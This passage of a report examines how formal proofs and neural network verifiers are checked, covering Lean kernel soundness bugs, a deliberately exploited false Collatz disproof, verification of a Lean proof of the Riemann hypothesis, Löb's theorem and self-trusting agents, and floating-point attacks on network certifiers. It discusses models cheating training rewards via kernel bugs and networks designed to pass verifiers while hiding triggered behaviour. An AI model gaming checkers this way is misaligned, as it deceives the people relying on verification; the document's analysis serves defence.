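When a capable adversary supplies the proofs, security therefore depends on whether anybody can find a flaw in every checker and exploit all of those flaws in one proof. More checkers still help because each gives an attacker another flaw to find, and updates help because they remove flaws that attackers can read about in public bug reports. In an October interview for Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura answered doubts about OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations partly by saying that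 members of the Lean community had run it through checkers they had built themselves. Such checks are good evidence against an accidental error, but their value against a deliberate exploit depends on how hard it would have been to fool all of those checkers together.

Training an AI model can amount to a search of this kind even if nobody intends it. Lean is attractive for reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for success, because it can grade proofs automatically. A model that found a kernel bug during training could use it to earn the reward for any statement, true or false. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post by two people who work with formal proof, says it is unclear whether OpenAI found its bugs by looking for them or because a model had cheated in this way.

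Max and Thomas, who wrote the post, have bet $256 on whether such cheating will fool experts. Max wins if, within a year, somebody publishes an AI-generated proof of an apparently significant result that passes comparator, and experienced Lean programmers take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. Max expects this because models trained by reward tend to cheat and are rapidly getting better at it. Thomas also expects models to cheat, but thinks experts will notice. Kumar's proof supports Thomas's view so far, since everyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could see the cheat, and anyone who wrote the bad definition as ordinary source code would have got an error message.

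However, Kumar used the trick openly to publicise his company, which works with Candle, a verified checker he helped to write. He also chose a conclusion that was bound to make people suspicious. A false proof of something experts already expected to be true would arouse much less suspicion.

### How much belongs in the kernel

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a lesson about design in *Why is it all in the kernel*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He objects that Lean's kernel does work that other programs could do. He says he isn't gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and a "new and monstrous" one could turn up tomorrow.

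Isabelle is most often used with higher-order logic, which is much simpler than Lean's type theory. Its kernel has no built-in notion of a nested type or a recursive function. When a user defines a tree, code outside the kernel builds it from more basic objects and proves that the result behaves like a tree, while the kernel checks each step. If that code has a bug, the construction normally fails with an error message. In Lean, the corresponding code is part of the kernel, so a bug there can produce a false theorem. HOL Light, a related proof assistant, has a kernel of only about 500 lines.

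A small kernel has drawbacks. Paulson himself writes, in *Papers on (Co)Induction and (Co)Recursion*, that deriving recursion from basic principles is "surprisingly difficult". Lean also stores proofs as expressions that other programs can recheck, and these expressions would grow if every definition came with its full construction. In a discussion among Lean users, Adjedj (2024) gave speed as the main reason for not translating nested types into simpler ones before they reach the kernel.

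That objection may be weaker now. Breitner has begun a project that translates Lean's inductive types into simpler forms and checks the translations. The Arena includes a checker called ind-models, apparently from the same project. This checker accepts none of the invalid proofs and needs only about 7% more processor time than the official kernel to check Mathlib.

The bugs of 2026 support Paulson's diagnosis, since the code for nested types caused many of them. A smaller kernel would have removed that source of false theorems, though Isabelle's history shows that it would not have removed every bug. Kubota quotes Makarius Wenzel, an Isabelle developer, who warned users of provers in Isabelle's family in 2016 that none of these provers had been 100% correct in recent decades. Wenzel added that anyone whose work depended on assuming otherwise should think again.

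### Was anything lost?

The Lean team drew a more favourable conclusion. Outsiders could read and attack the kernel, they reported what they found, and users had a repaired version within hours. De Moura's postmortem argues that independent checking still works, because the fake proof needed separate bugs in two programs to pass. The organisation that develops Lean has promised more testing and more independent kernels.

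Much of this is right, but the repair was fast only if we count from when someone reported the bug. VulnCheck's record lists every version of Lean 4 before the fix as affected. Throughout that time people considered the kernel reliable, and neither its small size nor its many users had exposed the fault.

The Collatz bug does not appear to have invalidated any established theorem. The repaired official kernel and 24 other checkers in the Arena accept all of Mathlib, which they would not do if any theorem in it still depended on the bug. Ordinary proofs were unlikely to trigger the bug because triggering it required a metaprogram.

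## How the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked

On 20 November 2026, four months after Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of AI-written Lean code. Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had found the proof with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line in the complex plane. These zeros control how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that the proof was correct.

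Nobody has read the whole Lean proof. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) puts the code at 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. At ten seconds a line and 2,000 hours a year, reading it would take about 24 years. Mint (2026) reports that Alpöge himself presented the argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. The case for accepting the proof therefore rested almost entirely on what various programs had done and why people trusted them.

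Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true. The conclusion therefore did not help in judging the proof, and a flawed proof would have aroused less suspicion than Kumar's proof did.

### Lean's guide to doubting a proof

Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof described as verified in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists them: is the statement the right one, does the code compile, does the code prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a bug in Lean? The two communities' joint statement covered much the same points, according to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*.

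*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, regardless of the model's intentions. It then describes four levels of checking.

The lowest level of checking is a pair of blue ticks that the editor shows beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The ticks guard against gaps in that proof and honest bugs in tactics, but they also appear when the proof relies on an earlier theorem that nobody has finished proving. Lean users can leave a gap by writing `sorry`, which Lean records as an axiom. The next level is therefore to list every axiom behind the theorem. Three axioms are standard, and any other means that there is a gap, an extra assumption or a calculation that the kernel did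 not check. Listing the axioms would catch someone who assumed the Riemann hypothesis in one file and "proved" it in another.

A metaprogram can also add a theorem to Lean's environment without the kernel checking a proof. The lean4checker tool guards against this by reading the compiled files and running the stored proofs through the kernel again. But it assumes those files are well formed, and a determined attacker could corrupt them.

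The manual's "gold standard" is comparator, the tool that stopped Hanson's disguised number in January. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, which isolates any hostile code from the rest of the machine, then exports the proof and compares its statement with the one in a trusted file. It can also check the export with more than one kernel. The manual recommends comparator only for high-risk cases, such as unaligned AI and prize competitions, and the Riemann hypothesis carries a million-dollar prize.

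### What the checkers did

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files without an error and published a log of his checks. Dozens of other people also compiled the code, and according to Xataka they all got the same file, which Sutherland's isolated rebuild matched byte for byte. This makes a faulty or compromised machine an unlikely explanation for the result.

The five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, all of which are routine in modern mathematics. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets users merge elements of a type that are related in a chosen way, as a clock face merges 1 and 13. The third, a form of the axiom of choice, picks an element from any type that has one.

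Sutherland then rechecked the proofs with several kernels. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the official kernel accepted every module when he replayed them one by one. So did lean4lean, although five modules passed only after he raised the limit on the number of steps.

The separate programs nanoda and con-leche accepted the complete export. Nanoda took 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 threads, which is about 37 hours of processor time if every thread was busy throughout, compared with 16 minutes for all of Mathlib in the Lean Kernel Arena. HeadTopics reports that con-leche took only 3 minutes and 15 seconds, which is surprising because the two programs need about the same processor time for Mathlib. Sutherland may have run them with different settings or on different hardware.

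*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that on 22 November, the day after the communities declared "full confidence" in the proof, the official kernel was still checking the complete export and an end-to-end check was still running. Xataka reports that all the kernels accepted the proof. The official kernel's run on the export probably had little to add, since the same kernel had already accepted the same proofs module by module. The run mainly served to rule out a fault in how Lean stores and loads compiled files, and the programs that had read the export already gave good evidence against such a fault.

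### Getting the statement right

None of this rechecking would expose a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Jason Rute, who works on AI for theorem proving, has used the example of a file that proves "1 + 0 = 0". Lean takes the meaning of the plus sign from the current file and the files it imports, so a file can change that meaning. If it defines a + b as b, then 1 + 0 is 0. The proof is valid and needs no suspicious axioms, so every sound kernel should accept it. A reader has to notice the new definition to realise that the theorem is not about ordinary addition.

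Comparator addresses this problem by keeping the statement in a trusted file that the prover does not control. In a December 2025 discussion, Rute said that Elliot Glazer wanted a separate file for each of many open problems. Anyone with a supposed solution could paste it in and immediately see whether it changed the statement or added an axiom.

The Riemann hypothesis already had such a statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they built up the theory of the zeta function in Mathlib, including a formal version of the hypothesis. It fits on one line. For every complex number s, if

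- ζ(s) = 0,
- s is not −2, −4, −6 or any other negative even number, and
- s is not 1,

then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even numbers are the well-understood zeros. The condition about 1 is needed because a Lean function must return something for every input, so Mathlib's ζ has a value even at 1, where the real function is infinite.

Neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote this line, so they could not have worded it to suit their proof. The communities confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is identical to it. Comparator and a similar function in con-leche also matched all five main theorems with the intended statements. Some of these theorems concern the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim to a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. They do not cover the wider classes of L-functions for which mathematicians expect the hypothesis to hold.

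One line can still hide a mistake, because the meaning of ζ depends on Mathlib's definitions of complex numbers, infinite sums, integrals and much else. Sutherland therefore also looked at whether the proof could be used to derive other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Some of these do not mention ζ at all. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if every positive whole number n satisfies

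σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) · ln Hₙ,

where σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, and Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.3. If somebody derives this inequality from Alpöge's theorem in Lean, a reader can understand the result without having to trust Mathlib's definition of ζ.

The formal statements of some other famous problems are less complete. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* collects formal versions of the problems on the same prize list, and marks those of the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem as incomplete and not valid targets. A correct Lean proof of either statement would therefore not solve the original problem.

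### Assumptions that survive the gold standard

Understanding AI concluded that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. Lean's manual has a longer list. Even after the strictest check, it says, a user is still assuming that

- Lean's logic is sound;
- comparator does its job correctly;
- the sandbox is secure;
- no bug affects all the checkers at once;
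- nobody has made a mistake in the trusted statement or been misled by it.

The work on the Riemann proof made some of these assumptions safer than usual. Hostile code that escaped from a sandbox would have had to corrupt dozens of machines in the same way. A second comparison tool agreed with comparator, and specialists had written the statement before there was a proof. A combination of bugs like the one Kumar exploited in July would have had to get past at least five programs. However, using more kernels does not address doubts about Lean's logic, since they all apply the same rules.

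Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of anything being amiss was "approximately zero". For comparison, Xataka cites the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, which Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced in 1998. Twelve referees studied it for four years and said they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then worked from 2003 to 2014 on a version that a computer could check.

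Sutherland's estimate seems reasonable, but it is a judgement. Nobody has measured how often these five programs together would accept a flawed AI-written proof of this size.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

A verified checker is meant to remove doubt about bugs, and sometimes about the logic too. Rute suggested in 2025 that "extra paranoid" users could run several external checkers or help complete Lean4Lean, a project to verify a checker for Lean. By the time of the Riemann proof, they could also use con-leche and con-ron. According to Mint, the joint statement describes both as having formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

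Such a proof can show just that the checker follows the rules of its logic or, more ambitiously, also that those rules lead only to true conclusions. The difference matters because Kumar's exploit depended on a kernel that broke its own rules, whereas a flaw in the rules would affect even a kernel that followed them perfectly.

In *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (2006), John Harrison tried to verify his proof assistant HOL Light, which has a very small kernel, using HOL Light itself. He described the kernel's rules in HOL Light, defined what it means for a statement to be true of a suitable collection of sets, and proved that each rule leads from true statements only to true statements. The rules can therefore never produce "false", since it is not true of any such collection. His model left out the rules for introducing new definitions, and it was a detailed copy of the kernel's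 code rather than the code itself.

HOL Light checked this proof of its own soundness, which looks circular because an unsound HOL Light could prove itself sound. The exercise was still useful because Harrison had to find a reason why each rule was safe. He would have failed to find one for a bad rule, unless he happened to use a bug in HOL Light.

Candle, a version of HOL Light that Kumar and three colleagues presented in 2022, has a proof that also covers definitions and extends down to the machine code that the processor runs. A different proof assistant, HOL4, checked this proof. The trusted base still includes HOL4, the formal description of the processor, and an assumption about which sets exist.

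Lean's logic is closer to that of Rocq (formerly Coq), where the MetaCoq project has pursued the modest aim of proving a checker correct. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues report that people had found about one critical bug a year in the Coq kernel. They wrote a new checker for most of Coq's logic and proved, in Coq, that it accepts only what the rules allow. The proof assumes that every calculation in the logic eventually stops.

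Lean4Lean, which Mario Carneiro started, follows the same general direction as MetaCoq, according to the Lean Kernel Arena. It has produced a complete checker written in Lean, a formal description of Lean's logic, and proofs that parts of the checker follow that description. Work on these proofs exposed one soundness bug, which the developers fixed. But as of January 2026, nobody had formalised the proof that Lean's logic is sound, according to the abstract of the POPL talk *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026). The lean4lean checker that accepted all 175,187 modules of the Riemann proof is therefore another separately written program, with proofs for only some of its parts.

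Con-leche is written in Lean and con-ron in Rust. They may well share a design, since only they and two similarly named programs accept an Arena test on which either verdict is acceptable. Con-leche and con-ron also both decline a few of the Arena's tests, including one large valid library. Declining can make a soundness proof easier, because the proof doesn't have to cover features the checker doesn't handle.

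The Arena's valid tests include a 669-megabyte file named "con-leche". Most of the other large files are named after the Lean projects they contain, so this one is probably an export of con-leche's own code and soundness proof. 27 of the 36 checkers accept it, including con-leche itself and the official kernel, which takes 3.6 minutes of processor time. Con-leche's acceptance of its own soundness proof would be about as weak as evidence of its reliability as Roxanne's gauge readings are of her gauge's, but acceptance by the official kernel and nanoda is not circular in this way. As with PBLean, even a perfect proof about con-leche's source code would leave Lean's compiler in the trusted base.

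### Why a soundness proof needs a stronger theory

Mint's account mentions no assumptions behind the proofs for con-leche and con-ron. If those proofs establish that the checkers never accept a false theorem, two results in mathematical logic imply that the proofs must either assume something beyond Lean's logic or cover only part of that logic.

Let T be a consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list, and let □φ be the arithmetical sentence that expresses "T proves φ". To establish its own soundness, T would have to prove □φ → φ (if T proves φ, then φ is true) for every sentence φ. When φ is the false sentence 0 = 1, this amounts to the claim that T does not prove 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that T cannot prove this.

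Löb's theorem, from 1955, extends the result to all other sentences. If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The proof adds ¬φ to T as an axiom to form a new theory, T′. Since T′ contains both □φ → φ and ¬φ, it proves ¬□φ, which means that T does not prove φ. But if T does not prove φ, adding ¬φ to it cannot cause a contradiction, so T′ has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that, so T′ is inconsistent. Since adding ¬φ to T causes a contradiction only if T proves φ, T proves φ.

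So T can prove that its proofs of φ are trustworthy only when it can prove φ anyway. The theorems are compatible with T proving that a checker follows T's rules, but they apply to the further step of concluding that what the checker accepts is true.

Harrison avoided the obstacle in two ways. In ordinary HOL Light, he proved the soundness of a weaker logic that lacks the axiom that infinite collections exist. He also proved the full logic sound by adding an axiom that provides a much larger collection of sets. MetaCoq's unproved assumption that calculations stop has a similar role, since it implies that Coq's logic is consistent.

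Lean's logic has an endless series of universes, which are types whose elements are themselves types, each universe larger than the last. Carneiro showed on paper in 2019 that this logic is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent after adding any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. These are infinities too large to reach from below by the usual ways of building sets, and standard set theory cannot prove that they exist. Any single Lean proof uses only finitely many universes. A checker that accepted only proofs with, say, ten universes could be proved sound in full Lean, where the higher universes supply the extra strength needed.

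Anyone who seriously doubts Lean's logic has at least as much reason to doubt the stronger theory that a soundness proof of this kind relies on, so the proof should not reassure them. In practice, such a proof helps catch mistakes in the code. In July, the official kernel did not check a label that it should have checked. An attempt to prove that kernel sound would have failed at the step for nested types, because that step would have been false.

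### An agent that must trust its successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied what Löb's theorem would mean for an agent that relied on proofs alone. Their agent takes an action only if it has proved, in a theory T, that the action will achieve its goal. It is considering building a successor that works the same way, perhaps on a faster computer.

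The agent builds a successor to handle situations that the agent has not thought through, so it cannot examine every action the successor might take. It needs a general proof that whatever the successor does will achieve the goal. The agent can easily prove that the successor will take an action b only after finding a proof in T that b achieves the goal. To conclude that b does achieve the goal, the agent needs □φ → φ, where φ is the sentence "b achieves the goal". By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this only for actions that it could already prove achieve the goal. It therefore can't approve the successor, even though both use the same standard of proof and there may be nothing wrong with either.

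The agent could approve a successor with a weaker theory. Suppose T₂ consists of T₁ plus the axiom that whatever T₁ proves is true. An agent that reasons in T₂ can trust a successor that reasons in T₁. But that successor can only trust one with a still weaker theory, so a chain that starts with T₁₀₀ runs out of theories after a hundred steps. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe technical ways to avoid this decline, but they thought these only partly resolved the puzzle.

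An agent that accepts only proof as evidence cannot trust a proof checker until the checker's reliability has been proven. People who use Lean do not demand such a proof. They can also consider how long mathematicians have worked with similar logics without finding a contradiction, and how hard others have tried to break Lean's kernel.

### Can anyone know a theorem that nobody has surveyed?

Computer proofs' reliance on such evidence troubled the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their proof reduced the problem to well over a thousand configurations, which a computer took more than a thousand hours to check. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had always expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning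 that a person could go through it and see that the conclusion follows. Nobody could do this for the proof of the four-colour theorem, so belief in the theorem rested partly on the reliability of a computer and its program, which people know about from experience. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem meant accepting that some mathematical knowledge is empirical.

Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary mathematical genius on Mars. After proving many results in the usual way, Simon begins to announce others and assures the Martians that he has checked them himself. They come to accept "Simon says" as a proof. In this report's terms, they treat Simon as an oracle. Tymoczko thought that people had better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians had for trusting Simon, but that appealing to a computer had the same form as appealing to Simon.

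The Riemann proof is further from a traditional proof than Appel and Haken's was. They understood the overall argument and left one large part of it to the computer, whereas Claude's argument used mathematics that Alpöge had not mastered. Claude is the closest counterpart to Simon in this case, but nobody had to trust Claude, because it supplied every step and the programs that checked those steps are short enough for people to read.

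Tyler Burge replied to Tymoczko in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). Burge held that people are entitled to accept a claim they understand if an apparently rational source presents it as true and they have no reason to doubt it. They do not first need evidence that the source is reliable. People rely on memory in the same way when they follow a long proof, and philosophers do not usually say that this makes mathematics an experimental science. A person has to see the computer's printed result, but on Burge's view seeing it only gives access to the justification and is not part of it. Knowledge gained from a computer can therefore be a priori, meaning that its justification does not depend on experience, even though the computer could be wrong.

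Burge's default seems a poor description of what happened in November. The summer's bugs had given people specific reasons for doubt, and the Lean community had instructed them in its own manual to treat an unreviewed AI-generated proof as hostile. They responded by collecting facts about particular machines and files, such as the byte-for-byte match. Burge could answer that these facts only removed the doubts, and that the justification still comes from the proof. That answer may work for a mathematician who can follow the proof in outline, but it is harder to accept for everyone else, who would have no reason to believe the theorem without those facts.

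Neither philosopher's position depends on whether anyone understands why the theorem is true. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, in which mathematicians set out the values of their field, describes proofs as a source of understanding as well as certainty. In the letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already released a draft explanation for other mathematicians. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prize, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, much like the social process that De Millo and his co-authors described in 1979.

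## Neural network verifiers and the arithmetic of real computers

Lean's kernel works on symbolic expressions, so it can follow its rules exactly. A neural network verifier has to reason about possibly millions of additions and multiplications, and computers round most of the results. The soundness proofs for most of these verifiers assume no rounding.

Neural network verifiers are usually applied to classifiers, such as a network that identifies the digit in a picture. The network scores each possible class and picks the one with the highest score. Some networks change their answer when someone alters the picture too slightly for people to notice. A verifier is supposed to rule this out for a given picture x and distance ε by showing that every input within ε of x gets the same class as x. That class need not be correct, so a network that labels every picture a 7 meets the requirement for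 every x.

### Bounds for two neurons

Suppose a tiny network has one input x and two neurons, a and b:

- a = max(0, x)
- b = max(0, x − 1)
- m = 1.5 − a + b

The output m is the correct class's score minus the score of the only other class, so the network gives the right answer as long as m is positive. At x = 1, a is 1, b is 0 and m is 0.5.

Interval bound propagation computes the lowest and highest value each neuron could have, one layer at a time. If x may move by 0.25, it lies between 0.75 and 1.25. Then a has the same range, and b lies between 0 and 0.25. The lower bound on m combines the highest a with the lowest b, which gives 1.5 − 1.25 + 0 = 0.25. This is positive, so the verifier accepts.

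If x may move by 1, a lies between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, and the same calculation gives 1.5 − 2 + 0 = −0.5. The verifier cannot accept the network, even though it is safe. The calculation combined a = 2 with b = 0, but a is 2 only when x is 2, and then b is 1.

An exact solver avoids this by splitting the problem into cases. When x is at most 1, b is 0 and m = 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. When x is between 1 and 2, m = 1.5 − x + (x − 1), which is always 0.5. Since m is at least 0.5 in both cases, the solver accepts. Both methods are sound over the real numbers, but only the exact one is complete. However, n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, so leading tools calculate bounds first, usually with sharper methods than the one in this example, and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

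### When the order of addition matters

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision keeps about 16. Near 10¹⁶ the numbers it can store are 2 apart, so 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶. As a result, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 and (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1, although both equal 1 over the real numbers.

A neural network adds up long lists of products, and the order of the additions depends on the software library and the processor. Two computers can therefore run the same network on the same picture and get slightly different scores.

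Rounding can also break a property that holds over the real numbers. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a function used in some networks' neurons. SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1) never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, though, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but an input about 0.000003 larger gives 0.93749994 because the addition in the denominator rounds up.

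According to Murray's *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), rounding can introduce errors both when the network runs and when the verifier calculates its bounds. A verifier that handles its own rounding perfectly can still be wrong about the network's.

### Violations of certified properties

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, an exact verifier that uses a commercial solver. They trained one network on handwritten digits and another on small colour photographs. For each network, they chose 32 test images that MIPVerify had certified and dimmed each image until MIPVerify only just certified it. They then searched within the permitted distance of the dimmed image for one that the network would classify differently when run. They did this for five ways of running each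 network in PyTorch, for a total of 320 cases.

The search found a violation in 82 of the 320 cases, with at least one in every implementation. The counts ranged from 8 out of 64 for one graphics-card method to 32 out of 64 for another, which is faster but rounds less accurately. The other 238 cases are not evidence of safety, because the search sometimes failed when the verifier ran out of time.

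CROWN, a verifier that relies on bounds, did better, certifying 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed ones. Loose bounds leave a margin for error. In the two-neuron example, interval bound propagation gave a minimum of 0.25 at distance 0.25, when the true minimum was 0.5. An exact solver has no such margin, so its verdicts are most vulnerable to error when a property only just holds.

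That protection disappeared when Jia and Rinard designed the network as well as the input. They built a network that CROWN certified but that failed under all five implementations.

### Networks designed to pass

Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, point out that authorities may come to require safety certification for AI systems and use verifiers to grant it. A dishonest supplier would then have a reason to submit a network that behaves well in the verifier's model and badly in use. Zombori and colleagues built such networks, with hidden behaviour that certain inputs trigger and that an exact verifier missed. They argue that a designer can make the gap between modelled and actual behaviour arbitrarily large.

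A verifier that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up gets an interval that always contains the exact real-number value, but the network's computed output can still fall outside it. Suppose a network's output is 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ and must exceed 0.5. A verifier that computes 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ first gets an interval containing only 1, which is correct over the real numbers, and accepts. If the network adds from left to right in double precision, 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, so the output is 0 and violates the requirement.

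In 2025, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity described this gap as the difference between theoretical soundness (correctly bounding the real-number output) and practical soundness (correctly bounding the deployed network's output). They proved that interval methods can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. They also built networks whose hidden behaviour depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested failed on these networks.

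Even a verified checker can fail in this way. Murray examined one by Tobler and colleagues that calculates in exact fractions and so never rounds. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the lead m can change as the input moves. If m is greater than L·ε at x, no input within ε of x can reduce m to 0. In the two-neuron example, L is 1 and m is 0.5 at x = 1, so the check passes for any ε below 0.5.

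The proof assumes that the network runs in real arithmetic, as Tobler and colleagues acknowledge. Murray searched for false verdicts on their three image networks and easily found some, but only at distances of about two millionths or less. A search through the certified test images at the distances people normally use found none.

Murray then altered the networks by adding large quantities that cancel out in real arithmetic but leave rounding errors behind, much as 10¹⁶ does in the sum above. The altered digit network classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and for 24 of those Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. For the altered clothing and photograph networks, the counts were 204 and 370, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified images. These counts are minimums, since the search could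 miss violations.

The certifier could not have detected the change, because it examines only the real-number version of the network, which the change barely affects. As with the verified distributed systems, the fault was in an assumption that the proof relied on but did not verify.

### Counterexamples hidden on purpose

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs, and these are hard to detect when nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 round of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, the tool Marabou certified every case in one set of problems. No other entrant found a counterexample (an input that breaks the requirement). The verdicts later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

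Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, dealt with this by building networks with known faults. They trained each network to misclassify chosen inputs while classifying the inputs around them correctly. They kept only the faults that strong automated attacks failed to find, because most verifiers run a quick attack before attempting a proof, and a fault found by that attack would not test the proof. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks, and a verifier that certifies any of these cases is wrong.

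Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, including two versions of Marabou:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both certified faulty networks that used average pooling, a step that replaces each small window of values with its average.
- The 2023 version of Marabou certified 29 of the 30 faulty cases in three other networks.
- PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims, although neither could handle the two networks of the transformer type.

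The pooling errors all came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use. It worked correctly only when pooling windows neither overlapped nor left gaps, and otherwise returned wrong bounds without warning. Because the two tools share this library, comparing them with each other might not have revealed the errors. The library's developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Marabou's developers suspected that its errors came from its connection to a commercial solver, but the exact cause remains unknown.

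These bugs can all occur without a hostile designer. The networks were artificial, but overlapping windows are an ordinary design choice. For an engineer checking a network built in good faith, such bugs seem more pressing than rounding errors.

### How the competition treats wrong verdicts

VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct verdict and takes away 150 for an incorrect one. A guess therefore gains points on average only if its chance of avoiding the penalty is better than 15 in 16. However, the organisers usually don't know the right answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that if two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample. If no tool supplies one, a verdict that the property holds counts as correct, so a false proof can earn points.

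A good record can mean little under this rule. One entrant, SobolBox, tries many inputs, searches around the most extreme results, and reports that a property holds if none of the results comes close to violating it. Its developer states that these verdicts are unsound. In the main track of the 2026 competition, SobolBox received credit for 204 of them and only two penalties. Most of the 204 are probably true, but the method did not prove any of them.

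Rounding also complicates how competitions score verifiers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples whose inputs fell outside the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property that another correctly refuted. Since 2026, the input must meet the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of one program. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the other tools lose none. Ladner and colleagues admit that this makes borderline results repeatable but still dependent on the program used. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and several other entrants ignore rounding in both the network and the verifier.

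Thirteen tools competed in July 2026. α,β-CROWN won, and Vibecheck came second. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. In the main track, Vibecheck received no penalties and α,β-CROWN received one. NeuralSAT received 94, 86 of them from one set of sentence-classification problems. Agate, a new tool, received the most, with 955. Its developer blames a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples, so the penalty counts do not measure only false acceptances.

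The competition has used a version of SoundnessBench since at least 2025. That year's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), describes every case as having a counterexample, so a tool could avoid false acceptances there by never reporting that a property holds. The 2026 version seems to mix cases with and without counterexamples, since five tools proved the property in 14 of its 60 cases. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on this set. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty there, although its own team had proposed the set.

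In the longer term, the organisers aim to require a proof with every verdict that a property holds, as SAT competitions do. Researchers often call such a verdict a certificate, but at present it usually comes without a proof that others can check. Requiring proofs would help against bugs like the pooling error, but not against rounding errors if the rules for checking the proofs also assumed real-number arithmetic.

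### What it costs to account for rounding

Murray's search supports the common reply that rounding errors are too small to matter, at least for honestly trained networks and ordinary images. A user might add a safety margin by verifying a distance of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. Jia and Rinard object that nobody has shown any such margin to be large enough. A designer can also make rounding errors larger, as Murray's altered networks do. A company checking its own network can therefore reasonably treat rounding errors as too small to matter, but a regulator checking someone else's network cannot.

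A verifier that did all its arithmetic exactly would be slow, and its verdict would apply only to a network that also used exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that supported this.

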